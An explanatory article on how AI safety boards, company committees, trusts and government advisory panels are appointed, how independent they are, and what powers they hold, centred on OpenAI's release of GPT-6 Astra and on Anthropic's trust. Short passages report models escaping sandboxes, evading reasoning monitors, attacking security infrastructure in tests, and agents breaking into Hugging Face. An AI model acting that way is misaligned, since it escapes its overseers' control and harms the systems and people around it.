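# AI safety and security boards: appointment, independence and the candour of leaders

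## Kinds of AI safety board and the terms needed to judge them

An AI safety board is a group whose job includes checking how a company or a government handles the dangers of advanced AI. The name covers bodies with very different powers. Some advise a minister or an agency and cannot give orders. Others are company boards that can dismiss a chief executive, committees of those boards, or nonprofits and trusts that choose the directors. Most of their work concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Regulators and courts are also relevant because they can compel a company from outside, though they are not boards in the usual sense.

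One release decision shows how these bodies fit together. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra.

### From the test results to the chief executive

A month before the release, OpenAI had warned that it could not rule out that Astra reached "Critical" for cybersecurity (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). That is the top level in the company's own rulebook, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time the company had given any model that level. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step. In one test it escaped a hardened web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath.

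The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company decides whether to release a model with such results. Technical staff first test a variant of the model that rarely refuses requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They put the results into a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report then lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reads both reports and can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before release.

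The group is strictly an advisory board. It makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The chief executive or the delegate can also act without the group altogether, since the framework denies the group any power to "filibuster". The same person appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms.

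Astra's leftover risk required judgement. The model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into cyber assistance, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving their assigned task, Sol tried 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, also reported a step backwards. Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information into its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitoring systems check for signs of misbehaviour, and it sometimes succeeded in evading those monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework gives one person the job of weighing such results against each other.

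OpenAI did not name the person in either of its September posts or mention any part its directors had played. It had disclosed more two years earlier, when its *Update on safety and security practices* (September 2024) reported that a committee of directors had reviewed the launch criteria and safety results for an earlier model, o1. An outsider reading the two posts can work out who was entitled to decide on Astra, but not who made the decision.

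The procedure was also changing. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said that a rewrite was under way. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development, and that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. That is looser than version 2, under which the group receives a report on every covered model before deployment. But the November wording also covers decisions made during training, so it does not necessarily mean that releases get less scrutiny.

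OpenAI does sometimes hold a model back on its own initiative. Later in September, it decided against releasing a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. The bodies above the chief executive matter in the harder case, when the safety staff want to stop a release and the chief executive does not.

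### Directors, their committees and whoever appoints them

A board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and is ultimately responsible for what the company does. Its members owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act with care and to put the interests of those they serve ahead of their own. Directors of an ordinary company serve the company and its shareholders, while directors of a nonprofit serve the nonprofit's purpose.

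OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This duty legally allows them to give up profit for safety but doesn't specify how much, so a board could probably defend either releasing or withholding a model like Astra as a fair balance.

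OpenAI's directors work under a tighter rule. The company restructured in October 2025, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions before they let it proceed. The most important of these, in the view of the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026), obliges the directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions, and to leave stockholders' financial interests out of account. (The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who favours a release can still argue that the release serves it.)

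Boards delegate subjects to committees of their own members. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the commercial company. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review release decisions and demand reports from management, and "the Board" can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework refers to only one board, but since the restructuring the foundation and the company have each had their own. The foundation's board seems more likely to be the one that can reverse decisions, because the committee belongs to it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a stronger power that came out of the agreement with California, which lets the committee halt a release even if the model would otherwise meet the company's safety thresholds.

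The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that the foundation keeps control of the commercial company, which it does chiefly by appointing the directors. It owns 26% of the company. In most companies, a shareholder's power depends instead on its voting share, the fraction of all votes it can cast at a shareholders' meeting. This can differ from the fraction of the company it owns, because some shares carry extra votes or special rights. Not For Private Gain adds that only the foundation has the right to appoint directors, but others can remove them too.

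Anthropic has divided the same powers differently. When it sold shares to the public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), appoints and can remove four of the seven directors, so the founders' majority decides only the other three seats. Judging by the documents Anthropic filed for the share sale, it is less clear than at OpenAI who would make the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate for the board to settle such questions.

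The supervising body and the supervised company often have people in common, though these arrangements assume they do not. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that, when OpenAI restructured, the company said every current member of the nonprofit's board would also serve on the commercial board, some as observers. An observer attends board meetings but has no vote, and usually owes the company none of a director's duties. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware required that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, not serve on the commercial board. The chair, Zico Kolter, now sits only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, is an observer at the company, so he is the second if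 an observer counts as not serving.

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, in which the member with the conflict takes no part in the discussion or the vote. This works well when the conflict concerns one contract or one appointment. But a person who directs both the nonprofit and the company has duties to both in every decision about a major release, and cannot sit out all of those decisions and still be a useful overseer.

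### Where the state comes in

Before the launch, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities. Its September posts do not mention approval by a regulator, and the Preparedness Framework gives no agency a veto over a release.

Legislation mostly requires the company to document and report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI publishes its procedures, documents its risk assessments for covered models and reports serious incidents to the authorities where the law requires it. For European purposes, the board of an Irish subsidiary oversees these risks. OpenAI still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside assessors now get a closer look. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*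 covers access agreements that OpenAI linked to the White House Accord, a voluntary commitment by six companies.

The state can also sue after an incident. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because its AI agents had escaped a test environment in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, and he wants a judge to order changes in how it operates, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI takes the problem seriously.

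No court has ruled on the claims. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the state has named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the company that the foundation is supposed to control. The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, which is little money for a company of this size unless there are a great many violations. A court order to change how OpenAI trains and tests its models would matter much more.

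### The five kinds of body compared

| Body | Who appoints its members | To whom it answers | Can it compel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government advisory board | The minister or agency head who sets it up | That official | No |
| Company board of directors | Shareholders, or whoever holds the right of appointment | The company and its owners, through fiduciary duty | Yes: it can overrule or dismiss the chief executive |
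| Board committee | The full board, from among its own members | The full board | Only with powers that the board or a legal agreement gives it |
| Controlling nonprofit or trust | Founders at the start; usually the sitting members after that | Its stated purpose, which courts can enforce | Mainly through its choice of directors |
| Regulator | The government; in the case of state attorneys general in California and Delaware, the voters | The government, the legislature and the courts | Yes, within the law, and often only through a court |

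The Preparedness Framework gives a government advisory board no part in a release decision. The best-known American example of such a board is the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2024 and appointed the chief executives of several AI companies to it. Such a board may influence officials' decisions, but it cannot stop a company that has decided to release a model.

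The practical difference between bodies that can compel a company is how quickly they can act. A committee that can halt a release can act on the model under review. A trust that can only replace directors has to find new ones, seat them and wait for them to act, and a launch may not leave time for that. OpenAI released Astra two days after it announced the Critical rating. Replacing directors is a serious threat over several years, but a poor way to stop a particular launch.

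### Four questions to ask of any such body

Safety boards differ in who appoints their members. OpenAI's advisory group and its safety committee may read the same reports on a model, but the chief executive chooses the group's members. The foundation's board, on which the chief executive is one of several directors, chooses the committee's members.

Independence here means having no ties that would give a member reason to favour the people or the company the board oversees. Such ties include shares in the company and, less obviously, a seat on the company's own board, which Delaware thought important enough to limit.

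The SSC can require information from management, so it depends on the candour of the people whose decisions it reviews. If they leave something out, the committee may never learn that there was a decision to reverse. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He was back within days, and an independent review later attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety.

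If someone uses Astra's abilities to attack a hospital or a bank, the people harmed will have had no part in accepting the risk. Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive accepts it on their behalf, and a committee of directors may object. Better appointment rules would not settle the political question of whether a company should make that choice at all, or whether it belongs with a regulator, a legislature or the public.

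## How governments choose AI advisers

An American president or department head can appoint almost anyone to advise on AI. The Senate does not confirm advisers, and most of them keep their outside jobs. The law regulates their work more than their appointment, with rules on public meetings, disclosure of investments and, loosely, the range of views among them. Those rules have exemptions, which officials have used for AI.

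The US Department of Homeland Security set up its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is much older, but Donald Trump chose a new set of members in March 2026. In October 2026 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, which then asked PCAST to study the risks of AI.

### The steps of an appointment

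A new advisory body needs a legal basis, either a statute or an order from the president. The Homeland Security board had both. The Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) cites President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and a section of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 that lets the secretary create advisory committees. PCAST's legal basis is President Trump's Executive Order 14177, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026).

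Agencies sometimes invite the public to nominate members, but Homeland Security said its notice was not a solicitation for membership. Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary at the time, chose the members. Biden's order called for AI experts from the private sector, academia and government, "as appropriate". Almost any list of accomplished people could meet the criteria in the PCAST order. It calls for "distinguished individuals and representatives from sectors outside of the Federal Government", as quoted in PC Gamer. AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026) also quotes the order's requirement that members have "diverse perspectives and expertise".

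Advisers must disclose their finances if they become government employees, but not if they attend as spokespeople for an outside interest. The Homeland Security notice included no test of honesty, so it did not require anyone to consider that OpenAI's directors had briefly removed Sam Altman over a lack of candour five months before he joined the department's board.

Members of the Homeland Security board could serve up to three two-year terms. But they served "at the pleasure of the Secretary", who could dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. Governments do use this power. Riddle (2026) reported in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* that hundreds of outside experts had lost their advisory posts since Trump returned to office.

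The last step is publication. In April 2024, PCAST, whose members were then Biden's appointees, discussed a report on using AI in scientific research and considered whether to approve it. Anyone could watch by livestream, and PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) are public. The Homeland Security board didn't have to work this openly, because Mayorkas had exempted it from the statute that normally requires such meetings to be open.

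### Balance, secrecy and conflicts of interest

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when a president or an agency sets up an advisory group that includes outsiders. The committee needs a charter, must announce its meetings and normally hold them in public, and must let people read its papers. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions the committee performs.

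The Act's reference to functions allows wide discretion in choosing members. A committee on chip manufacturing can consist mainly of people who make chips, because its work calls for them. The Act sets no quotas, and federal courts have disagreed about whether a judge can enforce the balance requirement, so someone who complains that a committee is lopsided may not get a ruling.

The Act exempts committees made up wholly of permanent federal officials, as well as those of the CIA and the Federal Reserve. Congress also let the secretary of homeland security exempt the department's own committees. Mayorkas did this for the AI board, citing the sensitivity of its subject. That sensitivity is a good reason to close a meeting about weaknesses in the power grid, but the exemption also removed the balance requirement, which has nothing to do with secrecy. The notice promised "a balanced membership",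 but nobody outside the department could use the Act to enforce this.

Balance mattered more than usual on this board because of how federal ethics law treats advisers. A *special government employee* works for the government no more than 130 days a year, paid or unpaid, and gives his or her own judgement. These employees normally file a financial disclosure, and they commit a crime if they take part in a particular matter that affects their own finances, unless an exemption or waiver applies. A *representative* speaks for an outside group with a stake in the subject, such as an industry or a trade union. Representatives are not government employees, so these disclosure and conflict rules do not cover them. Nobody expects them to be neutral, and in theory, members with opposing interests will be there to argue back.

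Homeland Security made every member of its AI board a representative and ruled out special government employees. Altman could therefore advise on what AI developers ought to do without disclosing his investments to the department or recusing himself. The department relied on balanced membership to deal with conflicts of interest, but it exempted the board from the law that requires such balance.

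### The Homeland Security board, 2024–2025

Federal News Network published the full list of 22 members. Sorted by employer, they were:

| Employer | Seats | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 10 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Sundar Pichai (Alphabet), Adam Selipsky (Amazon Web Services), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Shantanu Narayen (Adobe), Chuck Robbins (Cisco) |
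| Other companies | 3 | Ed Bastian (Delta Air Lines), Vicki Hollub (Occidental Petroleum), Kathy Warden (Northrop Grumman) |
| Civil rights, policy and research groups | 5 | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) |
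| Government | 3 | Wes Moore (governor of Maryland), Bruce Harrell (mayor of Seattle), Arati Prabhakar (White House science adviser) |
| Universities | 1 | Fei-Fei Li (Stanford) |

Companies held 13 of the 22 seats, and critics objected to how many chief executives would be advising on their own products. The board covered critical infrastructure, which the government divides into 16 sectors, including energy, telecommunications and healthcare. Information technology is one of them, so some technology companies belonged on the board. But ten members led firms that sell technology to the other sectors, and nobody on the list ran a bank or a hospital. The notice allowed up to 35 members, so the board had room for people who did.

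Mayorkas said he had deliberately left out social media companies. That kept Meta off the board, although it was then the best-known American developer of AI models that anyone can download and modify. Supporters of such open models could fairly say that the board heard mainly from companies that sell access to closed ones.

The board's main product, the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, came out in November 2024. It made separate recommendations for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. Developers, for example, should test their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of models that pose a heightened risk to infrastructure. The recommendations were voluntary, but the board endorsed outside assessment even though many of its members were industry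 chiefs. Because the board was exempt from the open-meetings rules, outsiders cannot easily tell whether its members argued for stronger or weaker recommendations.

The Department of Homeland Security's AI safety and security board ended within nine months. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, but the board also rested on the Homeland Security Act, so the revocation did not by itself abolish it. The department's new acting secretary dismissed the members of all its advisory committees the same week, before any board member had completed half a term.

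### The President's Council of 2026

When Trump re-established PCAST, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) promised scientists and technologists "from industry, academia, and government". Trump named the members 14 months later. The co-chairs are David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* names 13 others. Seven come from large technology companies: Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sergey Brin (Google), Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (both Oracle), Michael Dell (Dell Technologies), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) and Lisa Su (AMD). The other six are the technology investors Marc Andreessen, David Friedberg and Fred Ehrsam; Bob Mumgaard and Jacob DeWitte,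 who run nuclear-energy start-ups; and John Martinis.

Martinis, a Nobel laureate in physics, is the only university researcher on PCAST, Trump's science panel. The other 12 members are executives or investors, and at least nine of the 13 are billionaires, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*. Even in Trump's first term, seven of PCAST's 13 ordinary members were academic scientists. Under Biden, 19 of 28 were. Members are volunteers from outside the federal government (Taylor 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*), so they presumably join for influence or public service.

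Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told Scientific American that the list was unsurprising, because PCAST's membership tends to follow a president's priorities. Trump's are AI, quantum computing and nuclear fusion. Laura Greene, a physicist who served on Biden's council, praised Martinis and Su as outstanding in science and technology. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained that the council had no biologist. Trump could still add one, since the order allows 24 members. Evans counted 11 free places, but PC Gamer reads that limit as including the two co-chairs, which would leave nine.

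Only Huang and Su appear on both Trump's list and Mayorkas's. Both lead companies that design the chips AI models run on, and governments of either party seem to want them. The selection of frontier developers changed more. OpenAI and Anthropic had seats in 2024 but have none on the new council, while Meta, which Mayorkas excluded, now has its chief executive on it.

Presidents have usually treated PCAST's outside members as special government employees. If Trump has done the same, conflict-of-interest rules apply to people with some of the largest technology shareholdings in the world. The rules would probably constrain them less than one might expect, because they cover only "particular matters", decisions that affect specific parties or an identifiable group such as one industry. A report on AI's risks to society in general is likely to fall outside that definition, while a proposal aimed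 at the few frontier developers is more likely to fall within it. Even then, an exemption lets committee members take part in some general matters that affect their employer in the same way as its competitors.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its risk study

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence of any kind, so the name does not refer to machines that surpass people. According to a reported charter described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance is also a member.

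The Force differs from the other two bodies because its members are officials with their own departments. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). But Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, and Clayton has said the government would pursue any wrongdoing through that commission or the Justice Department, according to CNA. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

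The Force is probably exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, because its members work for the government. The charter reportedly also lists two external participants, Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. But a federal appeals court held in 2005, in a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, that outsiders bring such a group under the Act only if they have a vote or a veto. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump has said the Force will reach out to consumer and religious groups, but they have no seats on it.

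At its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026, the Force adopted its charter and commissioned PCAST to evaluate AI risk in three areas. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists them as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last presumably covers whether developers can keep their models within limits and who is responsible when they can't. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* says the Force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. However, its charter reportedly proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to report breaches.

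PCAST is an awkward choice for at least two of these subjects, biosecurity and accountability. By Cooper's account, it had no biologist in March, and it now has to assess biosecurity. Its members also include the head of Meta, a co-founder of Google and the head of Nvidia, whose companies have all signed the White House Accord and would be subject to any stricter regime. Members do not write the reports alone, which partly answers both objections. PCAST works mostly through subcommittees, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, do much of the drafting. They can supply expertise that the members lack, but the members still decide what to endorse.

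Clayton said that Sacks would lead the risk study. In September Sacks had told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*) that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". But KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he backed the warnings of Altman and Amodei and the idea of slowing down, and told companies to stop acting as if they needed anyone's permission. He seems to think that developers should restrain themselves. That is a respectable view, but it is also one of the possible answers to the accountability question his study has to examine. He is also an external participant in the Force, so he sits with the officials who will receive his findings.

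PCAST was due to meet on 6 November to advise the Force, but the administration postponed the meeting to 13 November. The White House did not immediately explain why, according to CNA's *Trump administration delays meeting of high-profile tech panel*. No report from the study seems to have appeared by early December. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, a period that ends on 12 February 2027 if counted from its first meeting.

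The Force has started work without waiting for the advice. On 12 November it discussed how to get infrastructure operators to report AI-powered cyberattacks. On 3 December it met the companies behind the Accord and agreed dates for controls on their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Force is therefore working out part of the policy on model control with the companies before PCAST has published anything on the subject.

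### Selection in the EU and at the UN

The European Union's AI Act creates a scientific panel to help enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission selects up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. They must have current scientific or technical expertise and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Each expert publicly declares their interests. The independence rule excludes Zuckerberg and Huang, regardless of their expertise. This strictness suits the panel's role because the panel can formally alert the Commission's AI Office that a particular model may pose a systemic risk, and a panellist employed by a competitor would have an obvious reason to send such an alert.

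In Europe, industry gives its views through a separate advisory forum. The Act calls for the forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, with seats for large companies, start-ups, civil society and academia. This is close to the American idea of representatives, except that the people who speak for an interest and the people who assess the science serve on separate bodies.

The United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general nominates candidates after an open call and the Assembly appoints them, so no single official can fill the panel with allies, as an American president or secretary legally could. Industry scientists can serve, but no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts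 of interest. The drawback is that governments get a say in which scientists assess the evidence, though this is perhaps easier to tolerate because the panel's reports do not recommend particular policies.

### Whether industry chiefs should have seats

Frontier developers know things about their unreleased models that no official or professor can find out alone. A chief executive can also tell a minister quickly whether a proposal would work, and can commit the company to it. This mattered for the Homeland Security board, whose framework was voluntary. Companies may have found it easier to accept its recommendation for independent assessments because their own chief executives had helped to draft it.

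But a company can share its knowledge without having a seat. Officials can call its engineers as witnesses, and the engineer who ran a test usually knows more about it than the chief executive does. Good access does not guarantee prompt bad news either. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and other firms disclosed a series of further escapes by AI agents, often weeks or months late. Independent researchers had found some of them first, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. (No federal advisory board then included the heads of OpenAI or Anthropic, so this is not a direct test of whether a seat would have helped. It is hard to see why a voluntary one would.)

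Companies readily follow advice they helped to write, partly because they kept out whatever they disliked. This weakens compliance as an argument for appointing their leaders to advisory councils. A council that includes Zuckerberg, Brin and Huang seems unlikely to recommend that the government license large models. If it did, the recommendation would carry unusual weight because it would run against the members' financial interests.

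On cybersecurity, the companies run many of the systems that need protection and share the public's interest in keeping attackers out. But on model control and accountability, the public may want the companies to accept burdens they would rather avoid. Europe's arrangement would let industry chiefs argue their case on that subject in one body while independent experts assessed the evidence in another. The Force has instead given both subjects to PCAST.

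## How frontier developers choose their safety overseers

When a government sets up an AI board, an official picks the members and can usually dismiss them. A company's safety overseers have to check the chief executive, so it matters how much say the chief executive and the founders have in choosing them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given most of the power to choose them to a separate body that doesn't answer to shareholders. The other four companies behind the White House Accord (Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia) have more conventional boards, and founders dominate the vote at three of them.

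### OpenAI's committee, with and without its chief executive

OpenAI's first safety committee included the chief executive, Sam Altman, whose decisions most needed checking. The board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 under four directors: Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). The other five members were senior employees, namely the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Six of the nine members therefore worked for OpenAI, and Altman was the boss of the other five. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June, when he became a director.

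The committee's first task was to review OpenAI's safeguards for 90 days and then make recommendations to the full board. Employees were useful for that because they knew how the company tested its models, but they were badly placed to judge whether Altman should release a model.

In September 2024 OpenAI's board rebuilt its Safety and Security Committee without Altman, Taylor or the five employees who had served on it. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members, all directors from outside the company's management. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, and Zico Kolter became chair. Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had joined the board a month earlier. The new committee also gained authority, together with the full board, to delay a release.

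Altman kept his seat on the board, so he still had one vote on who sat on the committee. The larger weakness in 2024 was that the board had made the new rules itself and could have reversed them at its next meeting.

### What the attorneys general fixed in 2025

The agreements of October 2025 took some of these choices away from the board. The OpenAI Foundation has the sole right to appoint the commercial company's directors and can also remove them, as Stokel-Walker and Delaware News report.

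The foundation is a nonprofit without shareholders, so its directors fill vacancies on their own board. The same small group also chooses the company's directors and the members of the SSC. Investors cannot vote the foundation's directors out, which protects them if they delay a profitable release. It also makes it hard for anyone else to appoint someone more sceptical if the group becomes too close to management.

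The foundation's power to remove the company's directors is weaker in practice than on paper, because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and would largely be voting to remove themselves. Delaware required only two of the foundation's directors not to sit on the company's board: the chair of the SSC and, within a year, one other.

Kolter may still attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever its directors regularly get, plus anything else they are given on safety and security. The other members of the SSC can sit on both boards. OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes, but the published commitments do not let her approve or reject a particular overseer.

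### OpenAI's three new directors of 2026

OpenAI announced two new directors in July 2026. David Vélez founded Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 135 million customers, and Robin Vince runs the American bank BNY. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027, for which experienced bankers are a sensible choice. But according to Semana's *David Vélez, fundador de Nubank, llega a la junta directiva de OpenAI*, they joined the foundation's board as well as the company's, so they now help to choose the members of the SSC. Because they serve on both boards, neither could be the second foundation-only director that Delaware had asked for.

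That director had to be in place by 28 October 2026. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the SSC in early September. He is a well-known researcher in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He previously led alignment work at OpenAI and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, which he left in 2024 for a government post.

The wording of Delaware's commitments suggests that Christiano meets the requirement, even though he is an observer on the company's board. Under the commitments, the SSC's chair, Kolter, counts as one of the two directors who stay off the company's board, but he also has full rights to observe its meetings. If observing amounted to serving, Kolter would fail the test as well and the commitments would contradict themselves.

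However, OpenAI appears to have just enough people to meet the requirement. If Kolter or Christiano resigned, the foundation would presumably have to find a replacement willing to stay off the company's board.

Christiano was an unusual choice because he took the seat while publicly saying that AI developers, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and called these numbers subjective beliefs. His appointment suggests that the board did not want only friendly overseers, though he is one member of the committee. He asked readers not to treat his joining as an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and to judge developers by "externally verifiable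 behavior and results".

### Anthropic's trustees and how they choose one another

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought that being a public benefit corporation was not enough. It pointed out that this legal form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders. The founders therefore let people with no financial stake in the company elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original mechanism, a special class of stock called Class T that lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. That number is now four out of seven.

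Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Anthropic says sitting trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", and trustees cannot have a financial stake in the company. Consultation might mean that the trustees tell management whom they have chosen, or that they drop any candidate management dislikes. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such consequential decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

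In the original design, trustees served one-year terms and voted on who would serve next. If that still holds, a trustee who falls out with the others can lose the seat fairly quickly. Short terms also let the trust correct a bad choice.

The trust is meant to have five members but has had four since October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity.
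- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve. He joined in the summer of 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on defence and technology. He joined in October.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, held the fifth seat until August, when he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Anthropic evidently allows someone to help choose the directors who oversee management and then go to work for management.

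None of the four trustees is a specialist in AI safety, although Anthropic lists that first among the kinds of expertise it wants on the trust. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. (An S-1 is the prospectus a company files with the American securities regulator before it goes public.) The trustees' main job is to find good directors, and a former central banker may well be better at that than a machine learning researcher. But they also advise Anthropic's leaders on AI risk, where a specialist would help, and they could appoint one to the vacant seat.

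### Anthropic's share classes

The founders control the three board seats that the trust does not fill, and they do so through Anthropic's stock. The stock has five classes, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and Financial Express describe from the prospectus:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
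| A | Public investors, and the founders for their own stakes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
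| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

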